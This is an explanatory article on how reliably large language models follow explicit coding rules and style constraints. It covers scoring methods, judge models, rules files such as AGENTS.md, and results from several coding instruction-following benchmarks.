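# Whether large language models can reliably follow explicit coding rules and style constraints

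## What does it mean for a model to follow a coding rule, and how is it measured?

Programmers who use large language models to write code usually want more than code that works. They also tell the model how to name things, which libraries to avoid, what language to write comments in, or how long a function may be. Here, a rule is an explicit requirement of this kind, on either the form of the code or how the model does the work. Research papers often call it a constraint. Adherence means that the output satisfies the stated rules. Functional correctness means that the code does what the task asks, which researchers usually check by running tests.

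### How a rule acts on the output

A language model handles text as tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, runs of spaces. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software running the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. If c is the text the model starts from and x₁ … xₙ are the tokens it produces, the probability of a particular piece of code is a product:

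P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) · P(x₂ | c, x₁) · … · P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The parameters are the numbers that turn the input text into these probabilities, and large models have many billions of them. Training sets their values, which then stay the same while people use the model. A rule that a user types becomes part of c and makes some continuations more probable and others less, without changing the parameters.

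The owner of a Python project might want names like `getUser`. Python programmers mostly write `get_user`, and a model trained on their code will tend to do the same. The rule may make `getUser` more likely than `get_user`, but some chance of the underscore remains. If that chance is 2% for each of forty new names, the chance that all forty follow the rule is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%.

Always choosing the most probable token would remove chance, but the most probable token can still be wrong. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) tested fourteen models this way on 1,000 Python problems with about seven rules each, and every model broke some rules. Anthropic tells users of its coding tool, Claude Code, that the model treats their written project instructions as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action outright, it recommends using a hook, a small program that runs before the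 action takes effect.

### Where people put the rules

In the simplest case, c is a single request that includes the rules. Companies that offer a model as a service usually put before the request a system prompt containing standing instructions that the user may never see.

Coding agents can also get rules from a file in the project. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits a project over many steps. It runs inside a harness, the program that supplies its instructions and tools, such as Claude Code or OpenCode. Most harnesses look in the project for a rules file, a text file with a name such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and copy it into the prompt at the start of a session (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026, *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*). The sample file in that paper starts with commands for installing and testing the project, followed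 by style rules, such as a particular syntax for imports, and working rules, such as running single tests rather than the whole suite. Rules files are now common. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found one in the top folder of 6,006 out of 22,854 popular, active repositories (26.3%).

Rules in these places can conflict, so some harnesses state an order of precedence. One agent's system prompt, reproduced in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), requires the model to obey every AGENTS.md file that covers a file it edits. If those files conflict, the more deeply nested one takes precedence, but direct instructions from the system, the developer or the user override them all. That ranking is also just text in the prompt, among a great deal of other text. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) captured what several coding agents send to their models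 and found that the user's own prompt made up less than 0.1% of each agent's latest request. Tool descriptions alone made up 77.4% of Claude Code's.

### Working code that breaks its rules

Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and states four rules. Names must be in snake_case, meaning lower-case words joined by underscores. The code must not import the `statistics` library. Every function needs a docstring, a short description at the top of its body. No line may exceed 79 characters. The model returns this:

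```python
import statistics

def middleValue(numbers):
    """Return the median of a non-empty list of numbers."""
    return statistics.median(numbers)
```

The function passes both tests, which check that `[3, 1, 2]` gives 2 and that `[4, 1, 3, 2]` gives 2.5. But it breaks two of the four rules, because its name is not in snake_case and it uses the forbidden import. A different function could follow all four rules and still return the wrong number.

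A linter, a program that checks code against style rules without running it, can report both breaches here if someone has added the banned library to its settings. Dos Santos and colleagues list naming, formatting, import order and line length among the rules such tools already cover. The linter can also confirm that the docstring exists, but not that it is true. If "median" were changed to "mean", the check would still pass, though any reader would object. *SWE-IF* (2025), a benchmark that relies on linters and similar automatic checks, sets a similar limit on what they can measure, which excludes API design, maintainability and elegance.

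Code in real projects can also pass tests while breaking rules. The coding rules for Django, a web framework, call for `assertIs` when a test compares something with true or false. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent's patch that passes Django's full test suite but uses `assertTrue` instead. A benchmark that only runs tests would count that patch as a complete success.

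Correctness and adherence are harder to separate than these cases suggest. One task in Gunnu and colleagues' paper is to write a web page that registers users. The model's code uses the required libraries and a safe form of database query, but it never checks the email address or the length of the password, and it stores passwords in plain text although the request required hashing. Gunnu and colleagues count these as two broken rules out of four. A tester could just as well call them bugs, since the program accepts input it should reject. The paper's thirteen categories of rule include input handling and mathematical computation alongside documentation and code structure, so a CIFE score reflects a fair amount of what the code does as well as how it is written.

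### Two rates that can differ widely

Let there be N tasks. Task i comes with kᵢ rules, and the model's output satisfies sᵢ of them. The rule-level rate is the average share of rules satisfied:

rule-level rate = (1/N) · Σᵢ (sᵢ / kᵢ)

The all-rules rate is the share of tasks with no breach at all. The square bracket below equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise:

all-rules rate = (1/N) · Σᵢ [sᵢ = kᵢ]

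The median function counts as one half in the rule-level rate and as zero in the all-rules rate. If a model does ten tasks with seven rules each and breaks one rule in every task, its rule-level rate is 86% and its all-rules rate is zero. Someone who reviews each output and fixes the occasional violation will care more about the rule-level rate, while someone who accepts code without reading it needs the all-rules rate.

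The gap between the rate at which a model follows each rule and the rate at which it follows all of them grows with the number of rules. If a model satisfies each of k rules independently with probability r, it satisfies all of them with probability rᵏ. At r = 0.9, that probability is 48% for seven rules and 25% for thirteen. In practice, breaches are not independent, and when they cluster in the same few outputs, the all-rules rate is higher than this estimate.

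The abbreviation CSR means different things in two of the main benchmarks. In *CIFE*, by Gunnu and colleagues, it stands for "Constraint Satisfaction Rate" and is the all-rules rate, while the rule-level rate is called SSR, for "Soft Satisfaction Rate". *MTAC-IFBench*, by Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), tests coding agents on projects that run over about seven rounds of requests, with some thirteen rules in force per round. Its CSR is the "Constraint Success Rate", the rule-level rate computed for each round, and its all-rules rate is called C-ISR. A CSR of 60% in *CIFE* therefore means that 60% of outputs followed every rule. In *MTAC-IFBench* it means that 60% of the rules were followed on average, which can happen even if no round followed all of them.

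CIFE also has a combined score, C2A, which is the share of outputs that are correct and satisfy every rule. Another language model judges correctness by reading the code, without running any tests, so C2A is not directly comparable to a pass rate from a test suite.

### Scripts, linters and judges

Calculating either rate requires a person or program to decide whether the output complies with each rule. A script can do this when compliance is visible in the code itself. The simplest scripts search the text for a pattern. More careful ones first parse the code into a syntax tree, a structured representation of its functions and statements, so that they don't mistake a forbidden function's name in a comment for a call to that function. A linter is a ready-made collection of such checks. A script always gives the same result for the same code, and errors are rare if it expresses the rule correctly.

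That condition causes problems when researchers want to check hundreds of rules and have a language model write the scripts. Dang and colleagues turned the contributor documentation of twelve open-source projects into 823 small programs, called checkers. Each has a precondition that finds what the rule applies to and a test for whatever it finds. For the mathematics library SymPy, one checker finds every commit (a saved set of changes) that the agent made and tests whether the summary line is at most 71 characters long. If the agent made no commit, the checker returns "not applicable" and the rule does not count for or against the agent. Before accepting a checker, the team ran it on one example that followed the rule, one that broke it and one to which it did not apply. Two experienced engineers then reviewed 150 of the checkers and accepted 87.2%.

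Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, tested scripts for rules taken from real rules files and found them less accurate. For each rule, a model wrote ten candidate scripts and ten test cases, and the team kept a script if it passed at least two cases and largely agreed with another script. On inspection, only 67 of 94 sampled scripts (71.3%) implemented their rule faithfully. The most common fault was to treat an example in the rules file, such as a specific file name, as the requirement itself, which makes the check too strict. Scripts could also be too lenient, since 62.3% of the accepted ones reported compliance when a commit contained nothing relevant to them. The team filtered out such commits by file type but warns that any it missed would inflate the results. Voria and colleagues used a much smaller model and a looser acceptance test than Dang and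 colleagues did, so the gap between 71% and 87% probably reflects how carefully the scripts were built more than how well scripts can check rules in general.

Where a rule calls for judgement, researchers use a judge model, a language model that decides whether another model's output satisfies the rule. In CIFE the judge is GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model, which reads the task, the rules and the code, and returns true or false for each rule with a reason. It cannot run anything. For rules on programming style or the order of work, Wen and colleagues use judge agents, which can open the project, run commands and inspect the result before they decide. They use scripts for rules such as required keywords and exact counts.

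| Method | Source | What people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written script | Dang and colleagues | Does the script match its rule? (150 scripts) | 87.2% accepted |
| Model-written script | Voria and colleagues | Does the script match its rule? (94 scripts) | 71.3% correct |
| Model-written script | Wen and colleagues | Is the verdict on the output right? (164 verdicts) | 92.1% agreement |
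| Judge agent | Wen and colleagues | Is the verdict on the output right? (236 verdicts) | 92.4% agreement |
| Judge model | Gunnu and colleagues | Is the verdict on the output right? | κ = 0.83 |

The last row uses a different scale, Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement expected by chance: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the chance agreement. The correction can be large. The two engineers who reviewed Dang and colleagues' checkers gave the same verdict 94.0% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.72, because two people who each accept 87% of cases at random would agree on about 78% of them. CIFE's kappa of 0.83 therefore does not mean that its judge is worse than the judge agents, and it is close to the 0.84 that the two human annotators reached with each other. CIFE also reports 85% agreement with humans, but that figure is about the quality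 of the rules (whether each is a single, relevant and objective requirement), not whether the code followed them.

An agreement of 92% is mostly reassuring for the rule-level rate, but the errors weigh more heavily on breaches, which are less common than satisfied rules. On breaches alone, Wen and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.887 for scripts and 0.845 for judge agents. F1 combines the share of reported breaches that are real with the share of real breaches that the method reports. Errors also accumulate in the all-rules rate. The judge agents' figures imply that they wrongly fail roughly one satisfied rule in twenty, if their mistakes are split evenly between wrongly failed and wrongly passed rules. At that error rate, a round in which the agent kept all thirteen rules would be recorded as fully compliant only about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). Very low all-rules rates on long lists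 of rules are therefore probably due partly to the checker as well as to the agent.

Finished code does not show whether an agent followed some rules, even clear ones such as "Run the linter." Voria and colleagues extracted 14,902 instructions from 621 versions of rules files, and their classifier labeled 44.0% of them as explicit, actionable and verifiable from the changed files. In the sample that a person checked, the share was 27.7%, so most of what developers write in these files cannot be checked from finished code alone. Dang and colleagues can check more instructions because they record the agent's commands as well as its final patch. About half of the breaches they found arose before the agent packaged its final commit.

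### What a marker comment can and cannot show

Ordinary rules are also weak tests because a model may comply with them by default. If it names a Python function in snake_case, it may be obeying the rule or doing what it would have done anyway. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, avoided this problem by requiring a marker comment. His rules file told Claude Code to begin each new or modified function with `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. After each session, a script parsed the changed code into a syntax tree and checked the first line of every function.

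Without the rules file, the marker appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so any marker that does appear is an effect of the instruction. The check gives a yes or no answer, works for any coding task, and can yield a dozen or more observations per session. The rule is also so simple that an omission is very unlikely to come from misunderstanding. These properties make the marker good for comparisons, such as whether a rule works better at the top of a file than at the bottom. The comparisons need many repetitions (McMillan ran every condition fifty times) because Claude Code offers no way to fix the random choices in token selection, and the same task comes out differently each time.

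The absolute percentages are much less informative, and they depend on the unit of counting. McMillan scores each function separately. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same marker in Python, `# @tracked`, in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, but counted a session as compliant only if every function the agent had added or changed carried it. An agent that writes sixteen functions per session and marks 95% of them, with lapses at random, would score 95% by function but only 44% by session (0.95¹⁶). Tsuchida and colleagues caution that their rates are specific to this kind of rule and this criterion.

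A marker also differs from most of what developers ask for. It serves no purpose in the program, requires no judgement and never conflicts with the task. McMillan calls it a proxy and leaves open whether his results carry over to more demanding rules, such as "never modify the schema without updating the migration". To follow that rule, an agent has to notice when it applies while doing other work on a database.

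## How often does a model satisfy every rule in a single piece of code?

The simplest test of rule-following is a single request that states all the rules and asks for one piece of code. Even in this test, models given five or more rules satisfy all of them between 0% and 84% of the time, depending on the model and on how the researchers chose the rules.

### Seven rules at once

Gunnu and colleagues took CIFE's 1,000 Python tasks from four existing collections, which include real chatbot conversations, data-science exercises and programs that combine several libraries. GPT-4o-mini, which later judged the answers, picked out the rules already present in each task and wrote five to ten more. With help from human annotators, it then dropped any rules that were vague, redundant or off-topic. The team wrote the remaining rules into the task description, so the tested model received continuous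 text with no separate list.

One task, which asks for a web program to manage a product inventory, ended up with seven rules. Three came from the original request: use the Flask framework, use a particular Flask library, and handle product numbers that do not exist. GPT-4o-mini added four more, which require the program to return JSON (a standard data format), accept JSON, use appropriate HTTP status codes, and validate its input. The last filter removed candidate rules about comments, unit tests, and splitting the code into functions.

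These are the results for six of the fourteen models:

| Model | Rule-level rate | All-rules rate | Correct and every rule satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.1-2B | 69% | 18% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 79% | 36% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91% | 64% | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 92% | 64% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 66% | 48% |
| o3-mini | 97% | 84% | 72% |

OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model that works through a problem in text before answering, did best, but it still failed more than a quarter of the tasks when its answers also had to be correct. Some models with similar results in the other columns differ in the last one. Qwen3-8B satisfied every rule almost as often as GPT-4o did, but the judge found only about half of its fully compliant answers completely correct, compared with 73% of GPT-4o's.

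According to the paper's abstract, strong models (those with rule-level rates above 90%) have all-rules rates of 39–66%. But in the paper's own table, the six models with rule-level rates that high have all-rules rates of 59–84%. The range across all fourteen models is 18–84%. The models are also old by now. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and o3-mini from early 2025.

### How small error rates add up

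GPT-4o satisfied 92.42% of its rules on average. If it had satisfied each of seven rules independently with that probability, it would have satisfied all seven in 0.9242⁷ ≈ 57.6% of tasks. Gunnu and colleagues found that it satisfied every rule in 65.6% of tasks.

A small part of the difference arises because tasks have different numbers of rules. If half the tasks had four rules and half had ten, the expected rate of full compliance would be about 59%. The rest suggests that breaches cluster in some tasks. GPT-4o broke at least one rule in 34.4% of tasks, and in those tasks it broke 22% of the rules on average, or one or two out of seven. Without clustering, the same overall number of breaches would have affected about 42% of tasks.

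A reviewer who finds one broken rule therefore has some reason to look for another. Asking for the same code again will probably help less than the 66% figure suggests, because a model that fails a task once is more likely than average to fail it again. Failed tasks tend to be harder, and in CIFE every model satisfied all the rules less often on hard tasks than on easy ones.

Clustering helps, but only to a limited extent. A model would have to satisfy each of seven independent rules 99.3% of the time to satisfy all seven 95% of the time. With thirteen rules, it would have to satisfy each one 99.6% of the time.

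### Adding style rules one at a time

CIFE's tasks differ in difficulty as well as in their number of rules, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of adding a rule. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, kept the tasks the same and changed only the rules. Their StyleMBPP benchmark uses 500 short Python problems from MBPP, a standard set of basic exercises. Each problem appears six times, with one to six of these rules:

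- Include the MIT License notice, a standard legal text for open-source software.
- Indent with exactly two spaces.
- Give every function a docstring.
- Keep every line to 79 characters or fewer.
- Use variable names of at least three characters.
- Do not use `==` or `!=` to compare a value with `True`, `False` or `None`.

The rules do not conflict, and programs check all of them, mainly with the linter Pylint. The all-rules rate falls as rules are added, but by very different amounts:

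| Model | 1 rule | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 86% | 76% | 72% | 68% | 68% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 95% | 89% | 79% | 68% | 58% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 90% | 79% | 68% | 45% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 82% | 66% | 48% | 30% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 84% | 67% | 48% | 29% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 40% | 24% | 8% | 0% | 2% |

How well a model follows a single rule does not reliably predict how well it follows six at once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than GPT-4o with one rule but almost never satisfied all six together. It still satisfied 80% of the individual rules, and it failed mostly because of the limit on line length. Claude kept to that limit 97% of the time when it was the only rule, but only 2% of the time alongside the other five. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 99% to 20%.

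Harada and colleagues do not explain why that rule became so much harder. The license notice may be part of the reason, because it adds several long sentences of legal prose that the model has to break into short lines. If so, the collapse at six rules happened because these two rules are hard to follow together, and a different sixth rule might have caused a much smaller drop. They had only one set of six rules to test, so we cannot tell from their data.

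Claude's result also shows that the compounding estimate can err in the other direction. The table below compares it with three measured rates:

| Model and benchmark | Rules | Rule-level rate | All-rules rate if independent | All-rules rate measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, CIFE | about 7 | 92% | 58% | 66% |
| GPT-4o, StyleMBPP | 6 | 94% | 69% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, StyleMBPP | 6 | 80% | 26% | 1% |

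When a model breaks the same rule in nearly every task, the all-rules rate drops towards zero however well the model follows the others. A user who knows which rule it is can fairly easily fix the breaches with a formatter, a program that automatically rewrites the layout of code, or can drop the rule.

The two benchmarks also rank models differently. On CIFE, o3-mini beat GPT-4o 84% to 66%. On StyleMBPP with six rules, o3-mini lost 37% to 68%, even at its highest reasoning-effort setting. The StyleMBPP paper cites this pair of models as evidence that reasoning models do better. o3-mini does do better on the paper's companion benchmark for ordinary text, but GPT-4o is ahead on StyleMBPP from four rules upwards.

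### Predicting the fall

Because testing every combination of rules is resource-intensive, Harada and colleagues also tried to predict the all-rules rate for six of the models. One obvious method is to multiply the rates at which a model follows each rule on its own. With six rules, this missed the true rate by 31 percentage points on average, because it assumes that a rule is as easy to follow alongside others as alone. Multiplying the rates measured with all six rules in force reduced the error to one point, but anyone who has those measurements can count the all-rules rate directly.

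A more useful method ignores which rules are present and looks only at their number, n. It fits a logistic curve to a model's results:

P(all n rules satisfied) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bn))

Here *a* sets the starting level and *b* sets how quickly success falls as rules are added. The team fitted the curve to one part of the data and tested it on problems left out of the fit. The three-rule tests also used new combinations of rules. The average error was six points with three rules and five points with six rules, and about 300 samples were enough to fit the curve.

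Predictions beyond the tested range were less accurate. A curve fitted to results for up to five rules missed the six-rule rate by nine points on average, and one fitted to results for up to three rules missed it by fourteen. Five of the six models had true rates of 13% or lower, so for them a nine-point error could be the difference between sometimes succeeding and never succeeding. A team that plans to impose ten rules should therefore test with ten instead of extrapolating from fewer.

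### Lenient judges

CIFE's scores depend on a judge model, unlike StyleMBPP's. Harada and colleagues found that a judge model can be far too lenient about long lists of rules. They compared GPT-4o's judgments with programmatic checks on ManyIFEval, their benchmark for ordinary text. With five rules per request, 57% of answers satisfied every rule according to the programmatic checks, compared with 82% according to GPT-4o. With ten rules, the figures were 21% and 66%.

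The bias is probably smaller on CIFE, because several ManyIFEval rules require counting letters, words or sentences, which is hard to do by reading. CIFE's judge also agreed well with human annotators. Still, the comparison gives some reason to suspect that CIFE's all-rules rates are too high, and that the true rates fall more steeply than CIFE reports as the list of rules grows.

### Rules chosen because models break them

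Newer models do not necessarily score higher, since some benchmarks leave out the easy rules. *SWE-IF* took most of its 30 rules from Ruff, a widely used Python linter. It dropped any candidate rule that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time without any loss of correctness. The remaining rules include a limit on the number of branches in a function and a required format for docstrings. Each problem comes with up to five rules.

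Of the 31 models tested, Claude Opus 4 did best on practical programming tasks when all the rules came in one request. It satisfied a single rule 89% of the time, three rules 64% and all five 47%. GPT-5's rates were 83%, 54% and 34%. On contest problems, GPT-5 had the best five-rule result, at 41%.

GPT-5 is newer and more capable than GPT-4o, yet its all-rules rate with five rules is 34%, half of GPT-4o's 68% with five StyleMBPP rules. The gap reflects differences in the rules far more than differences in the models. An all-rules rate can therefore be interpreted only alongside the list of rules tested, and someone choosing a model for a project would learn more from a small test with the project's own rules than from either benchmark.

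Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFEvalCode*, also made their benchmark hard on purpose. It has 810 questions in eight programming languages, each in an English and a Chinese version. The annotators removed questions that half of a group of leading models could already answer. Each remaining question has one program that tests whether the code works and another that checks whether it follows the rules, so the benchmark scores the two separately. These are some average scores on the English questions:

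| Model | Code works | Code follows the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.8% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 33.6% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.5% | 21.2% |

Models that wrote working code more often were only slightly better at following the rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote working code nine percentage points more often than GPT-4o-mini, but followed the rules only about one point more often. Yang and colleagues conclude that models are much worse at following the instructions than at writing correct code. This is true of the averages but not of every language. In shell scripts, GPT-4.1's code followed the rules 52% of the time and worked 40% of the time. In C#, it followed the rules 4% of the time. Each language has its own questions, so these differences may come from the questions as much as from the languages.

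The Chinese versions, which set the same tasks and rules, give a rough test of consistency. GPT-4.1's average for following the rules was similar in both languages, at 24.7% in Chinese and 23.0% in English. But across models, a model often followed the rules in one version of a question and broke them in the other, so its results on individual questions can be quite inconsistent even when its average is stable.

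Small differences in these scores are weak evidence, because the published tables seem to contain copying errors. In the English table, Llama 3.1 70B has the same sixteen language scores as Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. DeepSeek-R1's scores are identical in English and Chinese.

### Changes that developers asked for

In the benchmarks so far, researchers or models chose the rules. For *CODEALIGNBENCH*, Mehralian, Shar and colleagues (2025) collected rules from developers. Thirty developers, ten each for Python, Java and JavaScript, compared pairs of working solutions to the same problem. They picked the version they preferred and wrote instructions that would turn the other one into it. After sorting and checking, the team had 228 instructions, such as "Use list comprehensions", "Avoid using recursion" and "Use dynamic programming".

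Each test applies one instruction to one problem, so failures can't accumulate across instructions. The model gets the instruction either with the problem or afterwards, as a follow-up to code already written. Depending on the instruction, a program or a judge model (Claude Sonnet 4) decides whether the new code complies. In a check of 30 cases, the judge agreed with human reviewers on 26.

| Model (Python) | Instruction given with the problem | Instruction given as a follow-up |
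|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 88% |
| o3-mini | 70% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 62% |

Even the best models failed to follow about a quarter of single instructions given at the start, whereas most models in the StyleMBPP table followed a single rule at least 90% of the time. How Mehralian and colleagues matched instructions to problems probably explains part of this gap. They first collected the models' ordinary solutions, then chose instructions that applied to that code. For instance, they paired "Avoid using recursion" only with recursive solutions. Many of the tests therefore required something the model would not have done by default, unlike a typical docstring rule.

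Every model in the Python table did better with follow-up instructions, and the pattern held in the other languages. The median gain was 18 percentage points in Python, 15 in Java and 24 in JavaScript. Mehralian and colleagues suggest that the existing code gives the model useful context, or that following one focused instruction is easier than solving a problem and following an instruction together. But part of the gain may come from how the code was checked. For follow-ups, the checker had the code from before and after the change, but for instructions given at the start it had only the final code. An instruction such as "Remove unnecessary comments from the code" is much easier to verify with both versions.

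The result supports getting working code first and then asking for the change. It does not show that this works for a long list of rules, because each test used only one rule.

### Has the gap narrowed in 2026?

Among the models in CIFE, the gap between the two rates is smaller for better models. It is 51 percentage points for Granite-3.1-2B, 27 for GPT-4o and 13 for o3-mini. Much of this pattern would follow from arithmetic alone, because a model that rarely breaks a rule can have only a few answers that contain a breach.

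For models released in 2026, the closest evidence comes from a harder test. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 427 MBPP problems with twelve style rules each. Many of the rules contradict one another. For example, one might require two-space indentation and another tabs. Each rule has a numbered priority, and the model has to work out which rules win, on average six of the twelve. A task counts as a success only if the code follows every winning rule and passes its tests.

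GPT-5.4, the best model on these problems, succeeded on 60.9% of them at high reasoning effort and on 15.5% with reasoning turned off. The largest Qwen3.5 model reached 41.0%. Style violations caused more of the failures than broken code did.

These scores understate how well the models would do with compatible rules. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the number of winning rules fixed and varied the number of conflicts. Going from no conflicts to the maximum lowered scores by between 7 percentage points (Qwen3.5-9B) and 24 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). If conflicts lowered GPT-5.4's score by a similar amount, it would succeed on roughly 68% to 85% of problems without them. That would be an improvement on GPT-4o's 68% on StyleMBPP, which did not require the code to pass its tests, though the two benchmarks use different rules. The estimate is rough, and it counts only complete successes,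 so we can't use it to tell how far the gap between the two rates has closed.

Progress on style rules might not extend to the other rules developers set. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) argues that benchmarks underrepresent rules about which technologies to use, which dependencies to avoid and how to structure a system, although such rules are very common in professional work. It also finds that models are unreliable at judging their own compliance, so asking a model whether it followed the rules can't replace checking the code.

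## Which kinds of rule do models follow, and which do they miss?

Models do best on rules that a single name or keyword can satisfy, such as importing a particular library. They do worse on numerical limits, on properties of a whole program such as its speed, and on requests for good code quality. This ranking is rough, because benchmarks group rules differently and some categories look hard partly because of how the benchmark checks them.

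### Nine categories of rule

The most detailed breakdown comes from MultiCodeIF, a benchmark that Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following*. Its nine categories, divided into 27 types, cover explicit rules, such as naming conventions, and implicit ones, such as fitting in with existing code. Scripts check 16 of the types, and GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, judges the other 11.

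The main test has 1,526 tasks with one rule each. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the tasks from samples of real code, and people reviewed them. The paper gives the number of programming languages as 14 but lists 15, from Python and Java to Prolog and Haskell. It tests four large models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) and two small open-weight ones (Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-1.7B). All six are now well over a year old. The last two columns below are averages calculated from the individual models' scores.

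| Category | Example of a rule | Published average | Four large models | Two small models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Use the pandas library | 73.6% | 76.9% | 67.9% |
| Code context | Use a method from the supplied code | 71.3% | 78.3% | 60.9% |
| Exemplar | Follow the example code | 58.8% | 70.8% | 40.0% |
| Algorithm | Use dynamic programming | 54.7% | 64.4% | 42.7% |
| Scenario | Write for a programming contest | 52.3% | 64.0% | 30.0% |
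| Coding style | Use snake_case for variables | 51.8% | 57.9% | 44.0% |
| Data structure | Use a binary search tree | 49.3% | 53.2% | 43.3% |
| Interface specification | Return a list | 46.8% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| Code quality | Make the code readable | 33.0% | 46.3% | 3.5% |

The paper describes its averages as covering all six models, but most of these averages match the figure for only five, with DeepSeek-R1 left out. It reports that closed models averaged 52.7% on code quality, compared with 3.5% for small open models. The closed group includes DeepSeek-V3, which is open-weight, and Claude and GPT-4o alone averaged 58.5%.

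Code quality comes last mainly because the small models almost never satisfied the judge. Claude scored 67% on it, compared with 52% on interface rules and 50% on data structures. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 27% on quality, although it had the best result of all six models on algorithms. Because strong models differ so much on quality, the category average is a poor guide to how any one of them will do.

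The low interface scores are more surprising, because that category includes rules as simple as returning a list. Some of these failures may come from the checks. For example, one data-structure rule limits a list to 100 elements, and a script that reads the code without running it often can't determine how long a list will become.

The paper's abstract also gives a drop in success from 54.5% with one rule to 18.8% with several. Those figures are only for GPT-4o on data-structure rules, and "several" means four.

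### Where CIFE disagrees

Every model that Gunnu and colleagues tested on CIFE had the most trouble with rules on security and privacy, and on performance and optimization. The models did better on rules about input and output handling and error handling. The team published the category scores as a chart without percentages, so readers can compare only the ranking of categories with MultiCodeIF's.

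CIFE and MultiCodeIF have quite different rules about inputs and outputs, which may explain why these rules are easy in CIFE and among the hardest categories in MultiCodeIF. MultiCodeIF's interface rules mostly fix the types of a function's parameters and results, in many languages, and scripts check most of these rules. CIFE's example is "Exclude any combination that contains the number 7", which is part of the task. A model trying to solve the problem would follow it anyway, and the judge only has to read Python.

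CIFE and MultiCodeIF are closer on performance. CIFE gives the example of a required running time of O(n log n), and MultiCodeIF puts similar rules in its algorithm category. That category is in the middle of the table, perhaps because it also includes rules that only name an algorithm.

### What a rule demands

Category names don't fully show what the model has to do. The easiest rules to follow concern a particular word in the code. In *SWE-IF*, seven strong models given five rules at once followed 98–100% of library rules and 96–100% of error-handling rules on practical programming tasks. The paper attributes these high rates to the rules having explicit, local signs in the code.

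Some of those rules take no effort to follow, though. One requires `OSError` in place of older names for the same error, such as `IOError`. The linter checks only for the older names, so a program that never mentions file errors passes.

Models can still break a rule about a single word. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Hanzhang Tang told Claude Opus to fetch a web page without Python's `urllib` library, using raw sockets (basic network connections) instead. In all nine runs, the model used sockets for the connection but called `urllib.parse` to split up the web address.

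Word-level rules are also harder to follow when one rule includes many smaller ones. *SWE-IF* asks for docstrings in a named convention and applies all of the linter's docstring checks, so one badly formatted section fails the rule. On practical tasks, the seven models followed between 52% and 81% of documentation rules. Documentation was the weakest category for five of the seven models in the paper's tables, although *SWE-IF* describes it as consistently the weakest.

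A rule can also set a number, such as a maximum of two branches per function. This function breaks it:

```python
def sign(n):
    if n < 0:
        return "negative"
    elif n == 0:
        return "zero"
    else:
        return "positive"
```

The `if`, `elif` and `else` count as three branches. Changing `elif` to `if` and removing the `else` would leave two and give the same results. Every line of the original is ordinary Python, so someone has to count the branches to notice the violation. *SWE-IF* classifies branch limits as logic rules, which models followed between 71% (Kimi K2) and 94% (GPT-5) of the time on practical tasks.

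Other rules concern the program as a whole, such as limits on time complexity, which describes how running time grows with the size of the input, n. A function can look for duplicates in a list by comparing every pair of values, which takes time proportional to n², or by storing the values already checked, which takes time roughly proportional to n. Both methods give the right answer, so a model can break an O(n) rule with code that passes every ordinary test.

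In *BigO(Bench)*, Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve contest problems within a stated time complexity. They ran the code on growing inputs and fitted a curve to the running times. Under the benchmark's strict scoring, a problem counts only if the model succeeds for every complexity class included for it. The best model, Qwen3 32B, scored 6.5%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.8%, although it solves more than 70% of contest problems without a complexity rule. The curve-fitting agrees with human labels only 84% of the time, so some of the failures are probably measurement errors.

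Finally, some rules require judgement, so changing only the appearance of code is not always easy. Mehralian and colleagues divided their developers' instructions into structural ones ("Use list comprehensions"), semantic ones ("Use dynamic programming") and cosmetic ones, which affect only how the code reads. With Python instructions given at the start, GPT-5 followed 90% of the structural ones, 77% of the semantic ones and 55% of the cosmetic ones. The cosmetic instructions include adding comments to complex logic and removing unnecessary comments. A model can break the instruction to remove comments by keeping one that it treats as useful but the judge does not.

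### Habits, planning and vague wording

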